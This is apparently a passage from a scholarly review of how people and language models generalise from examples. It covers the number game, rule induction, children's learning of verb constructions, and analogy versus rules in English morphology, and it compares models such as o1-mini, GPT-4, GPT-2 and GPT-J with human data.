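where *C* is the hidden concept. Seven of the arithmetical sets in the model contain 16. The table follows their probabilities as the examples arrive one by one, starting from equal priors and leaving out the intervals for simplicity.

| Hypothesis | Size | After 16 | After 16, 8 | After 16, 8, 2 | After 16, 8, 2, 64 |
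|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of four | 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |
| Squares | 10 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 10 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiples of eight | 12 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

After one example, no hypothesis has as much as half of the probability, so the judgments are graded. The number 8 has a 0.37 probability of belonging to the concept and 36 has a 0.31 probability, with a different mixture of sets contributing to each. By the fourth example, one hypothesis has nearly all of the probability, so adding up probabilities amounts to following a rule that includes 32 and excludes 10.

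With 16, 23, 19 and 20, the best hypotheses are intervals of similar size. "16 to 23" covers eight numbers and "15 to 24" covers ten, so four examples favour the smaller interval by a factor of only 2.4. Many overlapping intervals remain plausible, and averaging over them makes generalisation decline gradually with distance from the examples, much as averaging over possible regions produced Shepard's curve.

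The concept "powers of two" is abstract but covers few numbers. It includes 32 and excludes 17, although 17 is much closer to 16. In this case, people arrive at the abstract rule because they are cautious about the size of the set, even though some of its members are far from the examples.

Narrowness alone explains people's judgements poorly, however. Tenenbaum tested a version of the model that always chose the smallest set containing the examples, and it explained 47 per cent of the variance in the ratings. He calls it "too conservative" for single examples and for sets like 16, 23, 19 and 20. A version that averaged over hypotheses but ignored their size explained 74 per cent. It did well on single examples, but its generalisations never narrowed with more examples, because "even numbers" kept as much support as "powers of two". The full model explained 91 per cent.

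How quickly people settle on a rule depends on how much the possible concepts overlap. In another experiment, people saw photographs labelled with a made-up word, such as "blicket", and picked out other blickets from 24 objects. After three Dalmatians, they concluded that the word meant Dalmatians, since the set of all dogs is much bigger. When the possible concepts were densely overlapping rectangles in a space of continuous features, it took about 50 examples to reach the most specific rule.

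The calculation assumes that someone draws the examples from the concept itself, as a teacher or parent would. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024) call this assumption strong sampling in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*. If the numbers came from somewhere else and happened to fit the concept, they would provide no information about the size of the set.

Tenenbaum also wrote the list of hypotheses by hand, guided by how people judge the similarity of the digits 0 to 9, so the model starts with the concepts it needs. Kevin Ellis's *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) instead used a language model to propose concepts in words and Bayes' rule to weigh them. The resulting model fitted the human data fairly well after 50 to 100 proposals.

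### Language models in the number game

Language models can also play the game directly. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and compared its answers with people's answers in a public dataset by Bigelow and Piantadosi. The dataset covers 255 sets of one to four examples, and at least nine people gave a yes-or-no answer for each number judged. For each set, Bazigaran and Sohn asked o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100 and averaged its answers over ten trials.

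On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, people's answers were 0.36 away from those of Tenenbaum's Bayesian model, and o1-mini's were 0.56 away. The difference was largest with a single example. Given one number, people accepted some of its neighbours and some numbers related to it by a rule, such as other multiples of five, while o1-mini accepted little beyond the number itself. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the model as people were.

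Bazigaran and Sohn then adjusted the split of prior probability between arithmetical rules and intervals. The best-fitting weight on rules was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. They conclude that people move flexibly between rules and similarity, while the language model leans towards mathematical rules. However, the two values are close, and 0.9 is already a strong preference for rules.

People and o1-mini differed more clearly in how they chose among hypotheses. The Bayesian model's distance from people was 0.30 in the best-fitting version that averaged over hypotheses, but 0.60 when it used only the most probable one. Its distance from o1-mini was almost the same either way (0.49 and 0.50). The closest match to o1-mini, at 0.42, was a version that ignored priors and chose the hypothesis with the highest likelihood.

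Under the size principle, that hypothesis is the smallest set containing the examples. The intervals include single numbers, so when 15 is the only example, the smallest set is 15 alone. This would explain why o1-mini stuck to single examples, and it means part of its behaviour was extreme narrowness rather than abstraction.

Without the size principle, the Bayesian model was still only 0.33 from people's judgements, hardly worse than the best version with it. This doesn't fit easily with Tenenbaum's account. One reason may be that the 255 sets include single examples, where Tenenbaum also found that size matters least, but the principle may also matter less to people than the results from his eight participants suggested.

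Other language models did not show o1-mini's pattern. DeepSeek-V3 largely failed to generalise beyond the examples, and Llama-3-8B, at its most deterministic setting, often accepted nearly every number or none at all. All of these models are now old.

*CogGym* (2026), which compares people and AI models on psychological experiments, includes a newer case from the same human dataset. Given 15, 39 and 35, only two of eleven people thought that 41 was likely to belong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted 41 in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd.

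A preference for narrow sets, which fitted o1-mini, can't explain this result. The interval from 15 to 39 contains 25 numbers and excludes 41, while there are 50 odd numbers, so on likelihood alone three examples favour the interval by a factor of 8. The newer models preferred a compact rule to a smaller set. But the researchers picked this trial because the disagreement was severe, so it doesn't show how often such disagreements occur.

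### Learning logical rules

Language models look more like people in an experiment on logical rules. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) reused a task and human data from Piantadosi and colleagues. A learner sees sets of one to five objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and must work out which ones the made-up word "wudsy" describes. After each set, the learner sees the correct labels. Of the 112 rules, 34 use words such as "and", "or" and "not" to combine an object's own features, as in "circle or blue". The other 78 depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object".

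For each rule, around 22 people labelled the objects in a list of 25 sets, about 75 objects in all. Loo and colleagues gave the same lists to ten language models as text. On the last quarter of each list, people labelled 83.5 per cent of objects correctly, and the best model, Gemma-7B, labelled 84.0 per cent correctly. GPT-4 was more accurate than people on the simpler rules (98.7 per cent against 93.2) but less accurate on rules that refer to other objects (73.7 per cent against 79.2).

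Loo and colleagues also checked whether a model made the same mistakes as people on the same objects. They fine-tuned Gemma-7B on human answers and tested it on new lists. Its predictions explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in how many people called each object wudsy. Rule by rule, its answers matched people's more closely than the best Bayesian model's did. That model searches for rules built from logical operators.

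Both models were fitted to human answers, but the comparison is still somewhat uneven. Fine-tuning adjusted about 2 per cent of Gemma's weights, more than a hundred million, which gave Gemma far more capacity to learn human habits. Two controls suggest that it learned more than surface statistics. A copy trained on the correct labels instead of human answers became very accurate but explained only 57.6 per cent of the variance in those answers. When the researchers left 20 of the rules out of the fine-tuning, the fit on those rules was not significantly worse.

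The fine-tuned model still behaved almost exactly like the original on rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, whose logic has no counterpart among the 112.

Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time it labelled a set. On the simpler rules, 96.3 per cent of its labels agreed with the rule it had just stated. Yet its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1 per cent of cases, compared with 82.4 per cent for the Bayesian model. On the harder rules, it never found an equivalent rule.

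When the true rule was "same colour as another object", GPT-4 answered that wudsy things are large circles, medium triangles, or small circles that aren't green. The researchers describe this as stringing together the features of earlier positive examples. Such a list has the form of a rule but works much like a store of exemplars. This one accounted for only 39 per cent of the labels GPT-4 had already seen. People might do the same, but when Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants for their rules, the descriptions were too vague to compare.

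### Where people fail to generalise

Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization*, divide human generalisation into three mechanisms: simple rules about known features, such as "people with small noses belong to family A"; similarity to remembered cases; and abstract rules that carry over to features the learner has never encountered. As an example of the third, people who had learned to sort rows of three bars by whether their lengths rose steadily could apply the same pattern to the brightness of circles.

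Their evidence of failure is mostly that people use rules too readily. Vermaercke and colleagues trained people and rats to divide stimuli in two ways. One followed a single dimension, while the other required both dimensions at once and had no simple rule. With enough training, both species learned both divisions equally well. On new stimuli, the rats did about as well as before, but people's accuracy dropped substantially on the division without a simple rule. In a similar task by Donkin and colleagues, about a third of participants used a rule even though it clearly didn't fit the categories.

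Thalmann and Schulz also report that people tend to begin with a simple rule and rely more on similarity to stored examples as they see the same items repeatedly. Players in the number game do the reverse, starting with similarity and moving to a rule. This is probably because each new example in the number game is evidence against some of the arithmetical concepts that players already know. In the category experiments, repetition adds no new information about the rule but gives people time to memorise the items.

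Once people have learned that one feature matters, they also find it hard to switch to another. Practice on a working-memory task often greatly improves performance on that task but not on very similar ones. Thalmann and Schulz propose that learning transfers when two tasks share representations, such as musical notes for someone who plays both flute and piano. They suggest that using the same mental process in both tasks is not enough.

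People also prefer simple rules when they continue a curve beyond the points they have seen. According to Wu and colleagues, people can interpolate almost any function with enough training, but outside the observed range they strongly expect a straight line and may treat even a quadratic curve as roughly linear. Standard neural networks interpolate just as flexibly but lack this bias towards straight lines. A Gaussian process can reproduce both the flexible interpolation and the bias with a suitable measure of similarity. With the usual measure, its predictions return to a default value far from the observed points, but a linear measure lets it continue the line. People can also combine patterns. In an experiment by Jagadish and colleagues, participants practised a straight-line pattern of rewards and a repeating one separately, then predicted the sum of the two with remarkable accuracy on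 the first trial.

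## How children learn which verbs fit which sentences

Players in the number game see only numbers that belong to the concept. Similarly, children learning a language hear what people say but are seldom told what nobody would say. English speakers say "give a book to the library" and "give the library a book", which linguists call the double-object construction. They say "donate a book to the library", but most reject "donate the library a book".

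A child who has heard *give*, *send* and *show* in both patterns could reasonably conclude that every verb of giving allows both. That rule is too broad, but no sentence the child hears contradicts it. Listeners won't expose the mistake by failing to understand the child, either. Perek and Goldberg (2018) note that people easily understand sentences such as "the child seems sleeping" or phrases such as "an asleep boy", although they rarely produce them and find them slightly wrong.

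Parents mostly don't correct their children's grammar, although doing so could solve the problem. Brown and Hanlon (1970) found that parents' approval depended on whether a child's sentence was true and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical. Later researchers found that parents rephrase ungrammatical sentences more often than grammatical ones. A child might learn something from this, but parents also rephrase plenty of correct sentences and let many errors pass.

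### The subset principle

One answer is that children should never adopt the broad rule. Suppose two grammars fit everything a learner has heard, and one allows only some of the sentences that the other allows. Under the subset principle, which Dana Angluin and Robert Berwick developed in the 1980s, the learner should choose the narrower grammar. If it is too narrow, the learner will eventually hear a sentence outside it and can expand it. A learner who starts with a grammar that is too broad may never hear anything that reveals the error.

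This is conservative in that it keeps to a narrow set. It does not depend on similarity of features, since *donate* and *give* are close in meaning and the smaller grammar still treats them differently.

The principle assumes a good deal about the learner. The learner must be able to tell which of two grammars is smaller, which is hard when hundreds of verbs can each take several patterns. The smallest grammar of all is a list of the sentences heard so far, so some other bias has to exclude that one. A single slip by an adult could also expand the grammar permanently. And the principle ignores counts: a thousand uses of *donate* in one pattern are no more informative than one use. (The size principle from the number game does use counts.)

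The clearest problem with the subset principle is that children overgeneralise. Melissa Bowerman recorded her daughters saying things like "Don't giggle me", which they are very unlikely to have heard from an adult. If children follow the principle at all, they don't follow it strictly.

### Staying close to familiar verbs

Young children are cautious with verbs. Michael Tomasello kept a diary of his daughter's speech during her second year. She used *cut* in only one simple pattern, but at the same age she used *draw* in several, including "draw on" and "draw for". The best predictor of how she would use a verb on a given day was how she had used it in the days before, and her use of other verbs predicted very little.

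Tomasello concluded that each early verb is an island with its own small grammar, and that children only later build general patterns across verbs. Lieven and colleagues found a similar reliance on particular words in twelve English-speaking children aged between two and three. About 92 per cent of the children's earliest multi-word utterances came from one of their first 25 word-based patterns, and the patterns differed from child to child.

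A child who only repeats adult patterns will still sound grammatical, so researchers can't tell from ordinary speech whether the child has learned an abstract rule. They teach children made-up verbs and control which sentences the children hear them in. Tomasello and Brooks showed children a bear making a sock roll or spin and said "The sock is tamming". Then a dog did the same to a toy car, and the adult asked what the dog was doing. The natural answer is "He's tamming the car". Only 6 per cent of two-year-olds and 19 per cent of children aged two and a half produced a sentence like this. Nearly all the children did so with a different made-up verb that they had already heard with an object.

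For *Differential productivity in young children's use of nouns and verbs*, Tomasello, Akhtar and colleagues (1997) taught two new nouns and two new verbs to ten children under two. The children used the nouns freely in new combinations, but hardly ever the verbs. General shyness about new words therefore doesn't explain their reluctance to use new verbs in new ways.

The "tamming" result has another possible explanation, however. English has verbs such as *fall* that never take an object. A child who has heard only "The sock is tamming" has some reason to suspect that *tam* is one of them, and an adult might also hesitate to use it with an object.

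Akhtar and Tomasello avoided this difficulty in *Young children's productivity with word order and verb morphology* (1997). They introduced a new verb without giving it a subject or object ("This is called dacking"), and asked children to "Make Big Bird dack Cookie Monster". Two-year-olds reversed the roles about half the time. The same children did better than chance with a familiar verb and with a new verb they had heard in full sentences. Three-year-olds could generally use word order with either kind of new verb.

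In *Acquiring basic word order*, Akhtar (1999) taught children word orders that English doesn't have. Thirty-six children, in three groups with average ages of about two years eight months, three and a half years, and four years four months, each learned three made-up verbs. They heard one verb in English order ("Elmo dacking the car"), one at the end of the sentence ("Elmo the car gopping") and one at the beginning ("Tamming Elmo the car"). The four-year-olds consistently changed the non-English orders to English order, while the two younger groups copied them about as often as they corrected them.

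A child whose grammar consisted only of separate verb islands would have no reason to correct "Elmo the car gopping". Abbot-Smith, Lieven and Tomasello (2001) take the mixture of copying and correcting as a sign that the younger children had a general pattern for word order, but a weaker one than older children had.

Children can remain cautious with new patterns well past that age. Boyd and Goldberg exposed five-year-olds, seven-year-olds and adults to an invented sentence pattern with its own meaning, then tested them on sentences that shared more or fewer words with the ones they had heard. The seven-year-olds generalised the pattern regardless of how many words were shared. The five-year-olds depended on the shared words and showed no sign of having learned which noun played which role.

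Wonnacott, Boyd and colleagues had more success with children of the same age in *Input effects on the acquisition of a novel phrasal construction* (2012). Their pattern put the verb first and meant that the second noun approaches the first. Five-year-olds extended it to new verbs after one day, and more strongly after three. They also generalised more readily after hearing the pattern with several verbs instead of one. The number of different verbs in a pattern (its type frequency) therefore seems to affect whether children treat it as general or as a fact about one verb.

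### Evidence of earlier abstraction

Children understand some sentences long before they can produce them. In preferential-looking experiments, a child sees two videos side by side and hears a sentence that matches one of them. Letitia Naigles found that two-year-olds who heard "The duck is glorping the bunny" looked longer at the video of the duck doing something to the bunny than at the video of the two animals moving next to each other. They had never heard *glorp* before, so they must have used the structure of the sentence.

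Tomasello objected that the word "and" in the contrasting sentence, "The bunny and the duck are glorping", could have pointed the children to the side-by-side video. Gertner, Fisher and Eisengart later avoided this problem by using two videos that both showed one animal acting on the other, with the roles swapped between the videos. Even 21-month-olds looked longer at the one that matched the word order.

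Children of about two seem to know English word order when tested on where they look, but not when asked to act out a sentence. The looking task requires only a slight preference for one of two scenes, while acting out a sentence requires the child to decide who does what and then perform it. A weak general pattern could be enough for the first task but not the second. This fits Akhtar's half-corrected sentences, and it means that asking whether a child has the rule is not very useful at this age.

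Naigles (2002) describes a wider version of the same contradiction. Infants who can barely speak pick out abstract patterns in strings of sounds, yet the language toddlers use shows weak evidence of general patterns. Her explanation is that children find the forms easy but have trouble connecting them to meanings.

Both camps cite children's errors as evidence. "You can't happy me" uses an adjective as a causative verb, so the child must have extended some general pattern beyond the words they heard it with. But such errors are rare before about age three, which is what Tomasello's account predicts if the general pattern takes years to form. The errors show that children build abstractions and sometimes apply them too widely, but not that the abstractions came first.

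### How children could unlearn an error

Whatever the order, children who say "Don't giggle me" eventually stop, and they must do it without much correction. Researchers have three main proposals.

Entrenchment means that every use of a verb in familiar patterns counts as evidence against patterns in which it never appears. If a verb that allows two patterns appears in each half the time, three uses will all fall in the same pattern by chance one time in four, and ten uses only one time in 512. A learner who notices this will become confident about common verbs first. Perek and Goldberg (2015) report that Wonnacott, Newport and Tanenhaus found this effect in an artificial-language experiment, where learners were less willing to use the more frequent verbs in a construction they hadn't heard them in, and found such sentences less acceptable.

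In pre-emption, only uses that compete for the same meaning count as evidence. "You made the baby giggle" is evidence against "You giggled the baby", because the speaker could have used the second form but chose the first. "The baby giggled" adds to the entrenchment of *giggle* but gives no evidence about how to express causing someone to giggle. Likewise, each "donate a book to the library" is a small piece of evidence against "donate the library a book". The child has to recognise that the two forms would have expressed the same meaning.

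The third proposal is that children learn which kinds of meaning fit each pattern. *Pour* describes how a liquid moves, and people pour water into a cup. *Fill* describes the state the cup ends up in, and people fill the cup with water. People don't say "pour the cup with water" or "fill water into the cup", but *spray* fits both patterns. Steven Pinker proposed that children sort verbs into narrow classes based on such meanings. Unlike entrenchment, this proposal covers verbs that the child has heard only once, provided the child knows exactly what they mean.

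Meaning alone doesn't help much with *donate*, though, since *donate* means nearly the same as *give*. Pinker's classes also depend on how verbs sound, and many verbs that don't normally take a double object, such as *donate*, *explain* and *contribute*, are longer words of Latin origin.

In *Semantics versus statistics in the retreat from locative overgeneralization errors* (2012), Ambridge, Pine and Rowland compared the proposals on verbs like *pour* and *fill*. They collected judgments of how acceptable 142 such verbs were in each pattern. Children judged a smaller set. A model that combined the verbs' meanings with their overall frequency explained the judgments best at every age. Adding the measure of pre-emption, a verb's frequency in the competing pattern, did not improve the model.

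That isn't strong evidence against pre-emption, because verbs that are common overall also tend to be common in the competing pattern, which makes the two counts hard to separate statistically. There is stronger evidence that counts and meanings both matter, which rules out any account in which children only keep a tally for each verb.

### How many exceptions can a rule have?

These mechanisms work on one verb at a time. The linguist Charles Yang asks instead when a child should treat a pattern as a general rule, and offers an exact threshold. According to his tolerance principle, a rule that could apply to *N* items survives if the number of exceptions, *e*, satisfies

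$$e \le \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

For 100 items, ln 100 is about 4.6 and the rule can have 21 exceptions.

The formula comes from an argument about speed. Suppose that speakers look for a word's form by going down a list from the commonest word to the rarest, and that a word's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. If all *N* words are on the list, the average search takes *N*/*H*<sub>N</sub> steps, where *H*<sub>N</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N* and is roughly ln *N*. With a rule, the speaker lists only the exceptions but has to go through all of them before applying the rule to a regular word. The average is then

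$$\frac{e}{N}\cdot\frac{e}{H_e} + \left(1-\frac{e}{N}\right)e$$

The rule is worth having while it takes fewer steps on average than the full list. For 100 words, the full list takes an average of 19.3 steps. The rule takes 17.8 with 21 exceptions, 19.1 with 23 and 19.8 with 24. The exact sums therefore give a limit of 23 exceptions, and the simpler formula gives a slightly lower one.

A rule can have proportionally more exceptions when the vocabulary is small, with up to 4 allowed in 10 words but only 144 in 1,000. A child could therefore adopt a rule early, apply it too widely, and then drop it without needing correction when the vocabulary grows and the exceptions pass the limit.

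For sentence patterns, the child first has to decide what counts as an exception, because nobody tells them that *donate* is one. Yang counts every verb that the child knows but has not heard in the pattern. A child who knows 50 verbs of giving can have at most 12 exceptions, so would need to hear at least 38 of the verbs in the double-object construction before generalising. Adele Goldberg has objected that this threshold is far too high, since speakers extend patterns on much less evidence. The finding that five-year-olds took up an invented construction in a day supports her.

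Schuler, Yang and Newport tested the threshold by teaching children nine invented nouns. In one version, five nouns followed a rule and four were exceptions. In the other, three followed the rule and six were exceptions. The limit for nine nouns is 4.1 exceptions. As the principle predicts, children extended the rule to new nouns in the first version and mostly did not in the second. But only in the first version did most of the nouns follow the rule, so a child who simply went with the majority would have behaved the same way.

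The derivation also has a weakness, because the term *e*/*N* is based on the assumption that exceptions are no more common than other words. If the exceptions are the most common words, as irregular verbs in English tend to be, every regular word would come after the last exception in the full list. The rule then saves time however many exceptions there are, so there is no threshold. Critics also doubt that speakers search through lists one word at a time. The principle may still predict children's behaviour well, but then it needs a different justification.

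### Could children store only examples?

Ambridge (2019), in *Against stored abstractions*, argued that children store no general patterns, whereas every account so far assumes that they end up with some. In his "radical exemplar" model, a speaker who needs a new sentence compares it on the spot with many stored ones, giving more weight to those that are more similar for the task at hand. The generalised context model classifies new objects in a similar way, but Ambridge's model covers the whole of language.

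Ambridge first argues that nobody can draw the boundaries of the supposed abstractions. "John feared Bill" and "John frightened Bill" are both fine, but "John laughed Bill" isn't. A category of verbs that take an object must be broad enough to include "fear" and "frighten", which give John and Bill opposite roles, and still exclude "laugh". If linguists split the category into narrower ones, the same problem arises within each.

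His second argument is that the particular examples people have heard affect them even where a rule would apply equally to all cases. For instance, they do better with sentences that have "he" as the subject and "it" as the object, a combination they have heard very often. An abstract pattern of subject, verb and object would not explain this advantage.

The journal published replies alongside the article. One of them, Adger's *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalisation*, begins with the sentence "Anson kept the picture in the shed". This can mean that Anson stored the picture in the shed, or that he didn't give away the picture that was in the shed. "Which shed did Anson keep the picture in?" has only the first meaning. Analogy with the statement should lead a learner to give the question both meanings.

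Adger explains the loss by the sentence's structure. On the second meaning, "in the shed" is part of the noun phrase "the picture in the shed", and English doesn't allow questions about something inside a phrase like that. The same restriction rules out "Which shed did Anson keep the picture that was in?" The two cases look quite different on the surface, so the learner can connect them only by representing the structure they share.

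Adger also argues from possessives that children don't hear more than two possessors in a row, as in "my neighbour's cat's tail", yet adults accept "my neighbour's friend's mother's cat's tail" and know of no limit on the number. To add more possessors, a speaker has to see "my neighbour's cat" as the same kind of thing as "my neighbour", even though the first contains the second.

These are good arguments against analogy between strings of words. They are weaker against analogy between examples that the child has stored with their meaning and grouping, but anyone who defends analogy this way is accepting some abstraction.

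Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020), in *Abstractions are good for brains and machines*, cite recordings from monkeys that had learned to sort images blending cats and dogs. Many neurons in the inferior temporal cortex responded to particular images. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded according to category, even when images in the same category looked different or images in different categories looked similar. Schuler and colleagues add that people attend to only part of what they see and hear, so the detailed store of examples that Ambridge's account needs may never form, and that comparing every new sentence with all of it may take too much computation.

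I think the recordings don't rule out Ambridge's account. An exemplar model also has to output a category, so a neuron that tracks the category could reflect the result of a comparison rather than a stored rule. The objection about attention is more serious because it concerns what gets into memory at all.

Another reply, *An exemplar model should be able to explain all syntactic priming phenomena*, draws on people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard. This happens in patients with amnesia and between languages. Similarity to remembered sentences does not easily explain the effect when the speaker has impaired memory for those sentences or when the words are in another language.

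In his response, *Abstractions made of exemplars* (2020), Ambridge changed his mind and accepted that the opposition between stored examples and abstractions was largely false. He still thinks that children store the examples they hear, within the limits of attention and forgetting, but now adds that children re-represent these examples at several levels of abstraction. His models for this are neural networks such as BERT and GPT-3, and he regards categories like "subject" and "determiner" as rough human descriptions of what such networks form. The revised view no longer conflicts with the evidence for abstraction, but it makes fewer definite predictions because it is compatible with nearly any mixture of general and specific behaviour.

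### Verb classes in a language model

The order of learning can still help distinguish the accounts. If abstractions grow out of stored examples, a learner should know facts about individual verbs before it treats them as a class. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an early, simple language model, using 450 checkpoints from its training.

Jian and Manning compared 35 verbs of transfer, such as *give* and *sell*, with 36 verbs of motion, such as *go* and *walk*. Both kinds take "to", but people give things to recipients and walk to places. For each verb, they cut real sentences off after "to the" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. They did the same for verbs that take "with", using 16 verbs such as *talk* and 16 such as *spray*.

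They measured the difference between two verbs' averaged predictions, *A* and *B*, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{JS}(A \parallel B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x A(x)\ln\frac{A(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x B(x)\ln\frac{B(x)}{M(x)}$$

where *M* is the average of *A* and *B*. The value is zero when the predictions are identical. If it rises between *give* and *sell*, the model has learned something that distinguishes two members of a class. If *give* differs more from the motion verbs than from the other transfer verbs, the model has learned something about the class.

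The transfer and motion classes separated 50 training steps before verbs within either class began to differ. In the other pair, both changes began together. Verbs within a class then kept drifting apart until the end of training, long after the distance between the classes had peaked. In tests of relative clauses and of whether verbs need an object, behaviour was also class-wide as soon as it began to change. However, the model learned relative clauses earlier for some verbs than for others. The median verb like *talk* began to show the pattern at step 950, and the median transfer verb at step 1,900.

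To check that the text alone didn't produce this order, Jian and Manning built a learner that only counts which words occur near each verb. Its representations of individual verbs diverged first, and verb classes emerged later. This rules out the idea that GPT-2 only stores examples, but not Ambridge's original model, which compares a verb with similar verbs before answering. The counting learner never combines evidence from different verbs, so it was bound to find classes slowly.

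The result shows that a learner can find verb classes early from text alone, with no grammatical categories built in. This weakens the claims that classes must come after item-by-item learning and that a learner who has them early must have been born with them. Jian and Manning present the result as an existence proof. They tested one small architecture on one language, and didn't limit its training text to what a child might hear.

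The experiment measured which nouns the model predicted after a verb and "to the", whereas the puzzle about *donate* concerns which patterns a verb allows. The transfer class contains *give* and *tell*, which take the double object, but also *explain*, which doesn't. A learner relying only on that class would be willing to say "explain me the plan". Jian and Manning leave these finer distinctions to later work, so their results don't address how learners stop making such errors.

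Testing a model early in training also differs from testing it on a verb it has seen only a few times, and Tomasello's two-year-olds had heard *tam* only a handful of times. A closer comparison would be to show a partly trained model an invented verb in one sentence pattern and measure the probability it assigns to that verb in the other.

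## Turning adjectives into nouns

Linguists argued about rules and examples in a smaller part of English, the past tense, long before they could test a language model. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland built a neural network that learned to predict past tenses from present tenses without explicit rules. They took its partial success as a reason to doubt that people need such rules. Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 with a 121-page critique. *A Phonologist's View of the Past Tense Controversy* (Hayes, 2000) recounts that the network failed most obviously on invented verbs such as *ploamph*. A rule that adds *-ed* to any verb works on *ploamph*, but a learner that relies on similar verbs has almost none to use.

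Pinker and Prince proposed that speakers form past tenses by two mechanisms. A single rule produces all the regular ones, while speakers memorise the irregular ones and sometimes extend them by analogy. For instance, adults asked for the past tense of the invented verb *spling* often say *splung*, on the model of *fling* and *flung*.

It is impossible to tell from a regular verb like *walk* whether a speaker uses a rule or examples, since both give *walked*. With the made-up verb *spling*, the general rule gives *splinged* and the nearest verbs give *splung*. The theories predict different forms only where similar words disagree with the general pattern or with each other.

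In *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, Albright and Hayes (2003) argued that speakers have many rules, each with its own degree of confidence, and use no analogy. People's ratings of invented past tenses depended on how the verb sounded, even when the past tense was regular, which a single *-ed* rule can't explain. Albright and Hayes also tested a purely analogical model, adapted from the generalised context model. It matched people poorly, partly because one very similar verb could make it produce an implausible answer.

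That result counted against one exemplar model but did not rule out others. *The English past tense*, a later reply, reports that a different analogical model, designed by Royal Skousen, does as well as the rule learner.

### Building rules from pairs of words

Albright and Hayes described their rule learner, the Minimal Generalization Learner, in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* (2002). The learner starts with a separate rule for each word. From *miss* and *missed* it gets "add a *t* sound after *miss*", and from *press* and *pressed* it gets "add a *t* sound after *press*".

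The learner then compares the two rules, working backwards from the end of the word. Both words end in an *s* sound, so it keeps the *s*. Their vowels differ, so it keeps only the features that the vowels share. It replaces everything before the vowel with a blank that any sounds can fill. The result is the narrowest rule that covers both words. Repeating this over thousands of verbs produces rules that range from very narrow to one that applies to any verb.

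Each rule has a scope, the number of known words it could apply to, and hits, the number it gets right. Dividing hits by scope gives the rule's reliability. But 5 hits out of 5 are less convincing than 990 out of 1,000, so the learner lowers the score of rules with little evidence:

$$p^{*} = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{scope} + 1}, \qquad \text{confidence} = p^{*} - z\sqrt{\frac{p^{*}(1-p^{*})}{\text{scope}}}$$

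where *z* sets how severe the adjustment is. If *z* is 1, a rule with 5 hits out of 5 has a confidence of 0.79, and a rule with 990 out of 1,000 has 0.99. Given a new word, the learner applies the most confident rule that fits it.

Albright and Hayes compared these scores with people's ratings of past tenses for 41 invented verbs. The correlation was 0.745 for regular forms and 0.570 for irregular ones. As the learner predicted, people particularly liked regular forms of verbs such as *blafe*. English verbs that end in *f* or a similar voiceless sound are always regular, so a narrow and very reliable rule covers them.

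### Fitting both models to a language model's training text

In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models generalise from nearby examples or learn abstract rules. They used two endings that turn adjectives into nouns, *-ity* and *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* mostly take *-ity* (*availability*), and those in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*). Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* vary, as *sensitivity* and *attentiveness* show.

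They studied GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, because its training text, the Pile, is public. They extracted from it the adjectives with these four endings and their corresponding nouns, then trained the Minimal Generalization Learner and the generalised context model on those pairs. Both models therefore had the same evidence about these words as GPT-J.

The researchers generated 50 nonce adjectives with each ending, such as *tegornable*, *friquish*, *cormasive* and *momogorous*. They checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns appeared anywhere in the Pile. They then compared the probabilities that GPT-J assigned to the two nouns, for example *cormasivity* and *cormasiveness*, and counted the more probable one as its choice. Because a prompt's wording can affect this choice, they averaged the results over 12 prompts.

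Hofmann and colleagues fitted each model in two ways. The type-based version counts each distinct word once, while the token-based version counts every occurrence, so a noun that appears a thousand times has a thousand times the weight of a noun that appears once.

The models can disagree on nonce adjectives such as *pepulative*. The rule learner applies the most confident rule that fits, which adds *-ity* after *-tive*, so it predicts *pepulativity* whether it counts types or tokens.

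The exemplar model generalises from similar words. Among the nouns formed from adjectives in *-lative*, 88 different ones take *-ity* and 27 take *-ness*, and the type-based version of the model also predicts *-ity* for *pepulative*. But some of the closest words have common *-ness* forms. For example, *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and *manipulativity* only 26 times. The type-based version counts each of these once, so they largely cancel out, while the token-based version gives *manipulativeness* 59 times as much weight. The token-based version predicts *pepulativeness*, as does GPT-J.

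Counting tokens strengthens the case for *-ity* across the whole class. In a 2024 version of the paper, Hofmann and colleagues report that nouns in *-ivity* occur about 15,000 times each on average, and nouns in *-iveness* about 3,250 times. But the exemplar model favours *-ness* for *pepulative* because of a few close neighbours.

### A tie and a narrow win

The table gives the share of GPT-J's choices that each model predicted.

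| Adjective ending | Rule learner, types | Rule learner, tokens | Exemplar model, types | Exemplar model, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| *-ish* | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| *-ive* | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| *-ous* | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

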